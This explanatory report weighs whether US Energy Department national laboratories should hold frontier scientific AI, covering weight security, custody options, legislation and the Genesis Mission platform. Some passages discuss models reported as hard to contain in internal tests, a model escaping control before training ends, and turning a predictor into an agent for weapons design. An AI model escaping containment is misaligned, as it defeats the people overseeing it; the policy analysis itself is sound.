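# Government National Laboratories as Custodians of Frontier Scientific AI

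## What would it mean for a national laboratory to keep a powerful scientific AI?

National laboratories are research institutions that a government owns and funds to do work too large or too sensitive for a university or a company. The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 of them. The oldest, in Berkeley, California, dates from 1931, but the system took its present shape from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. Three still look after the country's nuclear weapons. The others work mostly on accelerators, reactors, materials, fuels and the power grid, and several of the 17 run some of the world's fastest computers.

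Some AI models now answer scientific questions well enough that the same model could help cure a disease or build a weapon. One proposal is to keep these frontier models in public research institutions, and the DOE laboratories are the obvious candidates. Frontier models are those at or near the highest level of ability reached so far, and they count as scientific AI when people use them to predict, explain or design things in the sciences. A model's custodian is the body that holds it, runs it, and decides who may query it and what may leave the building.

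### The 17 laboratories and the people who run them

The Department of Energy's *Office of Science Laboratories* groups the 17 national laboratories by the part of the department that oversees them. Ten belong to the Office of Science, which funds mostly open, unclassified research. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy (DOE) Office of Science* (2024), the office is the largest federal funder of basic research in the physical sciences, and Congress gave it $8.24 billion for 2024. Some of its laboratories specialize, as Fermilab does in particle physics and Princeton in fusion, while others, such as Argonne and Oak Ridge, work in many fields. The laboratories also house user facilities, such as accelerators and light sources, that are open to outside scientists, including those funded by other agencies or by companies.

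Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains US nuclear weapons. The weapons laboratories also do much other science, from biology to cybersecurity, but their core duty is to keep the existing warheads safe and working. Smaller offices oversee the last four laboratories. Idaho works on nuclear reactors, the National Energy Technology Laboratory on fossil fuels, and the National Laboratory of the Rockies (until recently the National Renewable Energy Laboratory) on renewable energy. Savannah River serves the office that cleans up old nuclear sites.

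So putting the model in a national laboratory could mean placing it at a site designed for visitors or at one designed to keep them out.

A second complication is that the government does not run most of its own laboratories. The Department of Energy's *2024 Corporate Overview* (2024) traces the arrangement to the Manhattan Project. The government wanted control over bomb material, but it also wanted professors and industrial engineers, so it owned the sites and hired universities and companies to operate them. Sixteen of the 17 laboratories still work this way; the exception is the National Energy Technology Laboratory, which federal employees run. The department's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) lists each laboratory's contractor as of July 2026. Five universities (Chicago, Stanford, Princeton, California and Iowa State) each run a laboratory without partners. Battelle,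 a nonprofit research organization, has a role in running seven. Honeywell runs Sandia, and a group that includes the engineering firm Bechtel and the University of California runs Livermore.

The Department of Energy's *Office of Laboratory Policy* lists three advantages of this system. Contractors can hire scientists who probably would not work for the government directly, their fees average under 3.5% of operating costs (under 1% at the Office of Science laboratories), and the department can replace a contractor without dismantling the laboratory. The department is praising its own system, but the last point is hard to dispute. Fermilab's current contract dates from 2024 and Jefferson Lab's from March 2026, and both laboratories kept their accelerators. Contractors also have a reason to please the department. According to the Department of Energy's *Office of Science National Laboratories*,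 the Office of Science grades the contractors at its ten laboratories every year, and the grade determines their fees and can earn them contract extensions.

The AI would therefore have two custodians. DOE would own the site and set the rules, and employees of a university, a nonprofit or a company would operate the AI.

### Weights, training and queries

An AI model is mostly an enormous list of numbers called weights. Training is the process that sets them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes learning as a search for a function that does well on some objective, such as predicting how a cut-off text continues. The computer tries the current weights on the data, measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats. The search never finds the perfect function, but more computing power generally finds a better one, which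 is why people who train models want supercomputers. For example, the company Atomic Canyon wanted a model that could handle the language of nuclear engineering, and it turned to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's computer because it had to run a large body of data through the training process many times.

Querying a model takes much less computing power than training it. A user sends in a question, and the computer uses the weights to calculate an answer without changing them. The custodian can log each query, refuse it, or cut off the user's access.

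None of that works against someone who has a copy of the weights. The weights are a file, so a thief can copy them and leave the original in place. They are also portable. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes a press account in which an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of OpenAI's o3 model.

### Why a model that only answers questions is still dual-use

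Something is dual-use when it can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns agents, systems that pursue goals by taking actions in the world. But a model that has no goals and cannot act may still be unsafe to share, because people could use it to cause harm. The best way to test whether such a model would be safe is to examine the most careful attempt to design one.

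The 2025 paper by Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and his co-authors calls the design "Scientist AI". It has two parts, a world model that generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine that answers questions with probabilities. Its developers would train it on a fixed body of data and never reward it for what happens after it answers. It would keep no memory from one query to the next. It could still do a great deal of science. Given some observations, it would weigh the competing theories and propose experiments likely to distinguish between them. Humans would run the experiments, add the results to the data and repeat the process.

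A chemist might ask the AI how strongly a new compound would block acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that nerves depend on. Doctors prescribe mild blockers of this enzyme for Alzheimer's disease, but sarin also kills by blocking it. An accurate answer would help a poisoner as much as a pharmacologist, and making the model more honest or better calibrated would only make the answer more useful to both.

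Bengio and colleagues write that the design is intended to prevent accidental loss of control and that misuse needs further measures. Their example is a user who turns the predictor into an agent by asking how to build a dangerous new weapon, acting on the answer, and feeding the results back in as the next query. The remedies they name are technical guardrails, law, and security around the system, and providing that security is more or less a custodian's job.

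The gap is easier to see in a follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, where Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) turn the safety claim into a theorem about the question-answering part, which they call the Predictor. Training could produce any of a vast number of Predictors, a few of them dangerous. Suppose they are sorted into bands by how well they meet the training objective. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most by which training could multiply that share. Under the paper's assumptions, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many wrong answers that fit together. They expect C to stay small because nothing in the training rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. Neither number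 depends on who is asking the questions, and the paper puts deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor out of scope.

The design does include a release layer, a piece of code around the Predictor that can give an answer, withhold it or check it first. It withholds the answer when the estimated odds of harm from answering, compared with not answering, exceed a set threshold. But somebody has to choose the threshold, and somebody who stole the weights could run the Predictor without the layer. The layer also has trouble with the enzyme question, because the harm depends on who is asking. If the query carries a note that the user works at a hospital, someone has to have checked that the note is true.

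Scientist AI is still a design. The 2026 paper gives requirements for preparing the training data but no finished algorithm. In his introduction to an April 2026 interview with Bengio, Wiblin mentions critics who think Scientist AI may come too late to matter. By then Bengio believed that the same predictor could become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. If he is right, a custodian of the predictor is in effect also a custodian of the agent.

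People already ask ordinary chatbots harmful questions. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarized a Wall Street Journal investigation of queries from the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the Journal that most of them concerned poisons. Pearl judged that reliable books were probably still the greater danger. The queries are therefore evidence of demand for harmful information more than of harm.

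### Four jobs

It helps to split custody into four jobs, since different bodies can do them.

Storing the weights means keeping anyone from copying them. It leaves the least room for error of the four, because a single theft can't be undone. Running the model means supplying the chips, electricity and staff. This makes the weights harder to protect, because the model can't be used unless they are loaded onto a working supercomputer, where the people who maintain it can reach them.

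The third job is deciding who may query the AI. The laboratories have long controlled access in two very different ways. They review outsiders' proposals at the user facilities and check security clearances at the weapons laboratories.

The fourth is deciding what results may leave. This is hard because a researcher can carry an answer out in memory, and a large enough set of answers can be used to train another model. The 2025 Scientist AI paper suggests training narrow models on the outputs of a stronger one so that they inherit some of its ability. A custodian that guards the model file but publishes millions of answers therefore gives away part of the model's ability.

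Refusals complicate the last two jobs. Companies train their models to refuse certain requests, and the weights retain that training, but an institution that runs the model may want different behavior. Moving a model from a company to a government body does not automatically make it more cautious. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the US military sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates", a request that came to light through a public records lawsuit.

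### Three degrees of custody

A laboratory can test a company's model, host it, or train and own a model itself. Each option gives the laboratory more of the four jobs than the one before.

| Job | Laboratory tests | Laboratory hosts | Laboratory owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights | Company | Company and laboratory, a copy each | Laboratory |
| Running the model | Company | Laboratory | Laboratory |
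| Deciding who may query | Company | Laboratory, within its agreement with the company | Laboratory, under DOE rules |
| Deciding what may leave | Company, perhaps on the laboratory's advice | Laboratory, within the same agreement | Laboratory, under DOE rules |

Los Alamos National Laboratory has gone from assessing an OpenAI model to running one. The laboratory describes early work with OpenAI to assess the reasoning of the company's o1 model. OpenAI then agreed, in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, to install o1 or a related model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that all three weapons laboratories share. By August 2025, Los Alamos was running o3 on Venado on a classified network (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

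In a milder form of hosting, a laboratory controls access to a model that runs on another organization's machines. Sandia Lab News reports that since May 2024 Sandia's staff have had a separate copy of ChatGPT for sensitive but unclassified questions. Sandia decides who may use it, and it runs in a walled-off part of Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

A laboratory can own the computer used to train a model without owning the model. Atomic Canyon trained its model on a government computer at Oak Ridge, but the model was the company's project. To reach the third column, a laboratory would have to choose the data, train the model and keep it.

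Suppose a chemist at a university hospital has 500 candidate drugs for Alzheimer's disease and wants to know how strongly each would block the enzyme they target.

If the laboratory only tests the AI, the chemist asks the company and gets a list of compounds in minutes, or a refusal. Months earlier, laboratory staff tried similar questions and warned the company that the strongest compounds on such a list could resemble nerve agents. The company was free to decide how to respond to the warning.

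If the laboratory hosts the model, the chemist first needs access. On Venado as it stands, that would mean working for a weapons laboratory or finding someone there willing to ask on the chemist's behalf. A reviewer might then release 488 results and withhold the 12 strongest. The company's training could also lead the model to refuse for reasons the laboratory had no part in.

A chemist who wants to use the model goes through the same access controls and the same reviewer whether or not the laboratory owns it. But if the laboratory owns the model, it also chooses the training data. It could leave out the literature on nerve agents, or add secret measurements that no company has. It would also be responsible for mistakes and have to pay for the next version.

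### What has to be weighed

The two main arguments for laboratory custody, security and public purpose, favor different laboratories. The three weapons laboratories are better suited to security because they have guards, closed networks and decades of practice with secrets. Public purpose favors the ten laboratories under the Office of Science, which exist to serve outside researchers and have no product to sell. The Department of Energy (DOE) is trying to achieve both through the Genesis Mission, its program to join all 17 laboratories' computers, data and AI models into one platform. In *Genesis Mission*, the department promises to open parts of the platform to "qualified" researchers and companies, so outside access will depend largely on how DOE defines "qualified".

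Laboratory custody also has three drawbacks. The first is militarization. In its first year Venado worked on materials, disease treatment and the power grid, but Los Alamos had always planned to move it to classified use, and it now serves national security work such as the study of aging plutonium. The second is turnover, since presidents appoint the people in charge, Congress sets the budget each year, and contractors change. The third is restricted access, which affects people like the chemist, who may wait months for an answer that a company would have sold the same day. A laboratory could guard a model perfectly and still be a bad custodian if its security kept nearly everyone outside the weapons program from using it.

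## Why choose a national laboratory over a company?

Those drawbacks are worth accepting only if a laboratory would be a better custodian than the current one, which for the most capable models is the company that trained them.

### The companies are already custodians

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the public was in no immediate danger and that the newer standards, built to resist quantum computers, were unaffected. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods.

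The companies were therefore doing all four custody jobs, and the government advised them on what could leave their custody. In their statement, they cite no law that required them to do any of this.

Companies may soon hold back much more than they do now. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some favored keeping the models inside the companies and giving outsiders access through products for fields such as science and mathematics, an arrangement much like laboratory custody but with a company as the custodian.

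So the alternative to a guarded laboratory is often a guarded company, and the argument for the laboratory has to show that it would be the better guard. It rests on four premises:

1. Some models are too hazardous to release openly.
2. Companies protect their models less well than a government could, and they have commercial reasons to release them.
3. The laboratories have cleared staff, guarded sites, large computers and data that nobody else has.
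4. Laboratories answer, through DOE, to elected officials, while companies answer to their owners.

### Are some models too hazardous to release?

The cryptographic discoveries make this easier to believe than it was a year earlier. In November 2025, *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), written by three Los Alamos researchers, had used code-breaking to illustrate how AI lowers the cost of a dangerous discovery. A good method for factoring large numbers would break some widely used codes. Half a dozen mathematicians might produce one promising idea a year for such a method, at a cost of perhaps a million dollars. AI agents could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all might be worthless, but it is easy to check whether an algorithm works, and an attacker needs only one. Anyone with unrestricted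 access to a capable enough model could run that search without stealing the weights.

Withholding one model does not stop people from getting the same ability elsewhere. Generous and colleagues think it is currently impossible to keep people from the insights AI makes available. Safeguards on models are easy to break, openly released models are not far behind the companies' best, and the United States cannot control what other countries release. If a foreign laboratory publishes an equally capable model next year, continuing to guard the American one achieves little.

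But the first year can matter a lot. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems to the newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their earlier schedule, and others could also move faster. Generous and colleagues similarly argue that between a powerful model's creation and its spread, testers could still warn the people who have to prepare. On this view, custody mostly gives people time to prepare and is most useful in the first months after a model is created, which favors a custodian that can start immediately.

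The employees who spoke to Mills worried about containment as well as misuse, and described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the same would be true of keeping it at Los Alamos. A laboratory could at least isolate the model. Generous and colleagues want an air-gapped machine, meaning one with no internet connection, for studying AI that has escaped human control. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, warns that a sufficiently capable model could escape control before its training is finished, and a laboratory that receives the model only after training would be too late to help with that.

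### Company security and company motives

The research institute RAND grades the protection of model weights on a scale from SL1 to SL5, where SL5 is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company then met even SL3, the level for stopping criminal syndicates and insiders. Companies have been working on their security in the two years since. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to allow for more security. Outsiders mostly have to rely on the companies' own accounts of their progress.

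Even if the laboratories are much safer than companies, the security argument supports laboratory custody only where the company gives up its copy or never had one. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of stealing a model from the company in a given year and a 1% chance of stealing it from the laboratory (both numbers are invented). If the company hands over its only copy, the risk falls to 1%. If the company keeps its copy and the laboratory hosts a second, the risk rises to about 11% because the thief has two targets. OpenAI kept its own copy of o3 when it installed the model at Los Alamos.

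Motives are harder to judge. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a clause in Anthropic's safety policy, as it stood in 2025, that let the company relax its safeguards if a less cautious rival was pulling ahead.

Lockwood (2024), who has worked in both government supercomputing and the AI business, thinks the case against companies is overdone. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood points out that worried employees have left to found rival firms with private funding, and that a company's share price generally falls when it harms society. These points are fair for ordinary misconduct, but a share price falls only after the damage is done, which is too late if the damage is an epidemic. And as Belfield argues, companies do not have to bear all the costs that their risks impose on others.

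Both companies behaved well in the cryptography case, but it was a fairly easy test because they rely on the same cryptography as everyone else, and publishing an attack would have hurt them too. A harder test would be a model that is very profitable to sell but dangerous to people outside the company.

Moving a model from a company to a government relieves the pressure to sell it but adds pressure to beat other countries with it. Belfield ranks three ways to run a frontier AI project (by companies, by one national government, or by the United States with its allies and companies) on seven qualities. The national project ranks first only on security, and last on avoiding a race with rivals, keeping the peace, and resisting misuse by the people in charge. The company project ranks last on security, safety and legitimacy. These rankings are one scholar's judgment, and Belfield favors the allied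 version, which ranks first on most of the qualities, but the national project's weaknesses are plausible given the pressure to compete with other countries.

### What the laboratories have

The laboratories' strongest advantage is their data. US law keeps nuclear weapons information secret, so a company can't reliably check whether its model's answers would help someone design a bomb, but the weapons laboratories can. Other parts of the government also need the laboratories for this. In its summary of a proposal for a federal testing center, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the think tank IAPS writes that the Commerce Department would run the center but cannot originate some highly classified work, and would need secure rooms and computers from DOE or the Defense Department. The advantage is probably smaller for poisons, pathogens and code-breaking, where much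 of the relevant literature is public.

According to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 Senate bill, the 17 national laboratories have more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. But that figure covers every field, and a plasma physicist with a security clearance cannot replace someone who has trained a frontier model.

Whether the laboratories' computers are large enough depends on the job. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the full version of the proposal that IAPS summarized, cites an estimate that testing frontier models would take only 128 to 512 top-end AI chips. Meta trained one of its Llama models on 16,000, and xAI has a cluster of 200,000. A laboratory could find 512 chips, but running a leading model for thousands of scientists would be harder. Generous and colleagues write that there is currently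 "little ability to use the most powerful AI models" for many important defense needs, and they blame a lack of computing infrastructure and slow procurement. They were arguing for a large new AI computing facility at the laboratories, so they had a reason to emphasize the shortage, but they work at Los Alamos, and their admission still counts against the laboratories.

Putting a data center on a guarded site is not enough to secure it. The Federation's memo cites the consulting firm Gladstone AI, which judged that neither existing data centers nor the AI companies could stop a determined state from stealing a model. Reaching SL5 would take new research and construction at any site.

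### Answering to elected officials

Sitaraman and Pascal (2024) make the fullest argument from accountability in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper. In a passage that Lockwood quotes and disputes, they argue that if a model turns out to have catastrophic abilities, public employees should be the first to encounter it, because the public can hold them to account, while corporate engineers and executives have mainly economic incentives.

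Lockwood answers that the government's record is no better than the industry's. Sitaraman and Pascal partly agree, citing the surveillance of civil rights leaders and the bulk collection of personal data. They want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for any public AI.

The laboratories' origins complicate the argument for choosing them over a company. As Belfield recounts, the government paid for part of the Manhattan Project through a secret account and kept the project from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president, which left those officials unable to supervise it. Most laboratory employees also work for a contractor, which puts another layer between them and the voters. Federal law protects contractors' employees who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that this would cover many warnings about AI, because nobody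 can be very specific about a danger that has not yet appeared.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes what real accountability might look like in a government AI project. Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to stop the work. The developers would have to convince a supermajority of the board that the model was safe at several points: before the main training run, after it, before anyone used the model internally, and before giving it any new permissions. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, though a long pause would need approval from higher up.

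A laboratory does not automatically provide any of this, and Congress could impose much of it on a company. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators had drafted similar measures, including a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The need for accountability is a good argument for public oversight, but oversight does not require moving model weights to a laboratory.

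### What the proposals would hand over

Most of the actual proposals stop well short of making a laboratory the only custodian.

| Proposal | Who would hold the weights | What DOE or its laboratories would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Enlarged federal testing center (Federation of American Scientists) | The company, with a copy at the center for some tests | A supporting role, lending computers and classified space |
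| AI Risk Evaluation Act (U.S. Senate) | The company, with a copy at DOE on request | Power to demand weights, code and training data |
| Centralized government project (Hastings-Woodhouse) | The government | Possibly the whole project, if the government chose DOE to run it |
| Public AI (Sitaraman and Pascal) | The government for its models, companies for theirs | Possibly new data centers, models and staff |

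The Federation's memo proposes enlarging the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a small office in the Commerce Department that tests companies' models. In mid-2025 the center had about $10 million a year. Under the memo, it would get $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, with 80 to 150 technical staff and a small, air-gapped SL5 computer cluster. DOE would lend classified computers for sensitive tests until the cluster was ready. After that, the laboratories would provide extra capacity for less sensitive tests, whereas the IAPS summary assigns them the most secret work. In either version, another agency does the testing and the laboratories mainly provide facilities.

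The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would give DOE much more authority. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. The bill covers any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have to join a DOE testing program and hand over whatever the program needed, including the model's weights, or pay at least $1 million a day. DOE would run classified tests, report the results to the developers and send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. It would also draw up options, "including potential nationalization", in case AI that surpasses people at most tasks seemed likely to arise. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

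Even so, the bill would create a weak form of custody. A company that took part and supplied what DOE asked for could release its model regardless of the test results. The bill has no rules for how DOE must store the weights or when it must delete them, which matters a good deal if every extra copy is another target. It also does not mention the national laboratories, although DOE would presumably use them.

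The bill is also not close to becoming law. The latest action listed by the bill tracker Legisletter is its referral to a Senate committee on the day it was introduced. A year later, its two sponsors were still pressing for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson was warning against smothering innovation, and President Trump was dismissing the urgency of federal AI regulation altogether. Unless the bill passes first, it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

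A centralized project is the only one of the four that could leave the government with the sole copy of a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea and considers only how to make it less dangerous. One possible route is the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers. On a broad reading, the government could use the act to claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model, though whether that would work in practice is disputed. Belfield thinks outright nationalization is very unlikely, because buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars and seizing them would meet fierce legal and political resistance.

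Sitaraman and Pascal would have the government own data centers, train models and hire AI experts. It would regulate the private AI industry like a public utility but take nothing from it. That might produce good public models, but it would leave every hazardous private model in private hands. Congress has already let a version of this plan lapse. The 2024 bill that counted the laboratories' scientists would have set up a central DOE program to build AI models. Its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, is titled *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) and lists the bill as defunct, with a cost of $2.4 billion a year for five years.

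### Second-best models, or borrowed ones

The strongest objection to laboratory custody is that the laboratories do not train the leading models. If they build their own, they may end up guarding less capable models while the companies keep the dangerous ones. They could use the companies' models instead, but would then depend on the firms they were supposed to replace.

Pay is part of the difficulty in recruiting and keeping AI experts. Sitaraman and Pascal hope for "a more affordable mission-driven staff". Lockwood calls the idea absurd and predicts that AI experts will keep leaving government until it offers competitive pay, a compelling mission and a workplace that supports its best people. The laboratories are better placed than most of the government because contractors do their hiring and they have a real mission. But employees of AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, which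 a laboratory cannot offer.

Training a frontier model may also cost more than the laboratories can afford. Belfield estimated in 2024 that if past trends continued, a single frontier training run would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion within a decade. Even the low end is more than Congress gave the whole Office of Science for 2024. The defunct DOE bill would have provided $12 billion over five years, enough for about one run at the low end. The trend may not hold, but costs would have to be far below it for the laboratories to afford such a run.

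The laboratories' slow pace may be the most serious problem, because custody matters most when a model is new. OpenAI's ordinary customers were already using o3 by the time Los Alamos had it running. The laboratory's custody was useful for protecting secret questions and answers, but it didn't keep a hazardous model out of circulation. The models that frighten the companies' employees are the unreleased ones, which Mills describes as far more powerful than anything on sale.

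One reply is that a laboratory does not need the best general model if it has the best specialist one. FourCastNet, a weather model that the chipmaker Nvidia developed with scientists from Lawrence Berkeley and several universities, runs up to 45,000 times faster than conventional simulations, according to figures that Generous and colleagues cite. A model trained on decades of secret weapons data could be similarly far ahead in its own field, and a laboratory would be the natural place to keep it. This argument is good for specialist models, but it hardly applies to a general model that can find weaknesses in cryptography. Generous and colleagues also expect the laboratories' future work to rely on agents built from frontier models.

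Lockwood replies that dependence is normal. DOE has worked with companies such as IBM and HPE for decades to get its supercomputers, and nobody thinks it should make its own chips. The comparison works only up to a point, because a computer maker gives up the machine on delivery, while an AI company keeps the weights, trains the successor and decides whether the laboratory will get that too.

The strength of the objection depends on the degree of custody. It hardly applies to testing, which takes a few hundred chips, a modest staff and a legal right to see the model. The laboratories' secret data also gives them an advantage in testing, at least on nuclear questions. The objection is stronger against hosting, because the laboratory gets whatever version the company is willing to install and the company's copy remains a target. It looks close to fatal for a laboratory that wants to train and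 own a general frontier model on anything like present budgets.

Under Belfield's allied project, the companies' own staff would do frontier training at a few heavily guarded sites, on terms that let the companies profit. Laboratories would not have to match company pay, and if the weights never left the site, there would be no copy elsewhere to steal. The project would need hundreds of billions of dollars and companies willing to join, and Belfield ranks it as the least feasible of the three options.

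## What has the Genesis Mission built?

Those proposals have not been carried out, but DOE has spent a year building the Genesis Mission, a national program to speed up science with AI. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025 through Executive Order 14363, which compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. The program requires DOE to approve users, run models and protect data, so it is a good guide to what kind of custodian DOE would be, even though its stated aims do not include keeping dangerous models out of circulation.

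### What the order requires

The order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for building and running the mission's computing system. The president's science adviser provides general leadership and coordinates the other agencies. The secretary may delegate daily operations to a senior political appointee, and Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, now directs the mission.

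Section 3 orders DOE to build the American Science and Security Platform (the Platform), which must have six parts:

1. Computers powerful enough to train large models, including the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud systems.
2. AI agents and related software that can explore designs, evaluate results and automate research.
3. Predictive models, simulations and design tools.
4. Foundation models for particular sciences. A foundation model is a large, broadly trained model that people adapt to many tasks.
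5. Secure access to data, whether it belongs to the government, belongs to companies, is already public or comes from simulations.
6. Robotic laboratories and production equipment that AI can direct.

The data and the foundation models matter most for custody. The order describes the federal government's collection of scientific datasets as the world's largest. A model trained on these datasets could be worth stealing, because it can retain some of the data.

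Section 5 comes closest to setting rules for a custodian. DOE must write standard agreements for sharing data and models. It must also decide who owns, licenses and sells what the mission produces, including inventions from AI-directed experiments. Outside partners must meet "uniform and stringent" standards for data access and cybersecurity, and users must pass "the highest standards of vetting and authorization".

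The order requires DOE to write these rules but leaves their content to the department. Suppose a company lends a laboratory a model, and the laboratory's staff retrain it on forty years of reactor data. The order requires a policy on who owns the new weights, but that policy could favor either the company or the laboratory. The order also does not require any company to hand over a model, and it does not specify what DOE should do if a model on the Platform turns out to be dangerous.

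### The first year

DOE began with programs it already had. *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025) reports that the first awards, in December 2025, combined new projects with some that dated from 2024. Two of these projects became the core of the Platform. DOE funded four laboratories to build the American Science Cloud, which hosts models and data for researchers. It also funded Argonne to lead the Transformational AI Models Consortium, which develops scientific models and the software around them.

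Companies joined quickly, and by early January 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) had signed agreements with 24 organizations. The department's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI among them. In February, DOE set up a membership body, administered by its contractor TechWerx, to match companies and universities with laboratories, as the department's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes. By December, 70 partners had committed $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects* (2026).

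DOE also held an open competition for research projects, which drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. In July, the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) listed 278 winners, with universities leading 168 and national laboratories 87. Most were small, nine-month projects to test whether AI helps with a particular piece of research. In October, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) added 18 more and gave a first-year total of 297, although the two announcements add up to 296. On the same day, DOE launched a graduate fellowship; section 5 of the order had called for such programs.

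The titles of those two announcements differ because an executive order changed the government's term for AI. In July the department wrote about "AI-driven" discovery, and by October it wrote about "Super Intelligence". The order, dated September 29, 2026, told federal agencies to use the new term but didn't change the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people. DOE now uses it for AI in general, so *The Genesis Mission Platform* can describe an "SI-driven discovery system" without meaning that anyone has built a superintelligence.

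The order set deadlines in days from its signing, but an official quoted in FedScoop's *Energy official says agency will deliver Genesis Mission goals* described the schedule as "on an ongoing basis", and the record appears largely to fit that description. The table draws on three Department of Energy sources: slides presented in March 2026; *ModCon* (2026), a May presentation about the models consortium; and the anniversary summary in *FACT SHEET* (2026).

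| Deadline | Requirement | Public evidence of delivery |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | Send the president's science adviser a list of at least 20 national challenges | DOE had published 26 challenges by March and had 33 by November |
| February 22, 2026 | Identify computers, storage and networks | The March slides list supercomputers, data facilities and planned machines |
| March 24, 2026 | Identify the first data and models, and plan how to add outside data securely | Unclear; in May, staff were still identifying datasets and preparing them for AI |
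| July 22, 2026 | Review robotic laboratories | Unclear; the order did not require DOE to publish the review |
| August 21, 2026 | Try to demonstrate a working Platform for at least one challenge | Oak Ridge scientists were using parts of it in the spring |
| November 24, 2026 | Report to the president | DOE published a fact sheet that day; the order did not require it to publish the report |

DOE has therefore done reasonably well on what outsiders can check. The August deadline was the most demanding. The March slides list the Oak Ridge project among those already working on the challenges, which is fairly good evidence that the department met that deadline.

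But the order set no deadline for vetting users. According to the March slides, a group of experts was still devising the plan for vetting and cybersecurity four months after the order. Four months later, DOE promised hundreds of outside teams access. An agency that saw itself mainly as a custodian would probably have started with that plan.

### How a scientist uses the Platform

Most users access the Platform through the American Science Cloud. It links computers, data and software that stay at the individual laboratories rather than being gathered in one large data center.

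Suppose a university chemist leads one of the teams that won an award in July. Employees of many of the national laboratories can sign in with their work logins, but employees of her university cannot, so she applies for an account and waits for approval. She then registers her project, which must already have a Genesis award. Her colleagues apply for their own accounts and ask to join the project, and she approves them. According to the American Science Cloud's *Getting Started*, DOE gives resources to projects and never to individuals, so a scientist who leaves the project presumably loses access.

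The cloud still has few users. In May 2026, only people at DOE laboratories could log in, according to *Intro to AmSC for HEP* (Childers, 2026), a presentation for particle physicists. GovCIO Media & Research's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI Enabled Research* reported that the first awards opened the cloud to 342 organizations. The cloud's own instructions, however, limit access to the small-project teams that have completed a planning questionnaire and received DOE's approval.

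Once inside, the chemist reaches AI models through the Model Access Gateway. She can type into a chat page or create a token, a kind of long password that lets her software send requests automatically. The gateway checks the token, passes the request to the model she chose, and counts the use against her project's allowance. Because every request goes through this single address, DOE can cap a project's use, replace a model or keep a record of the questions and answers.

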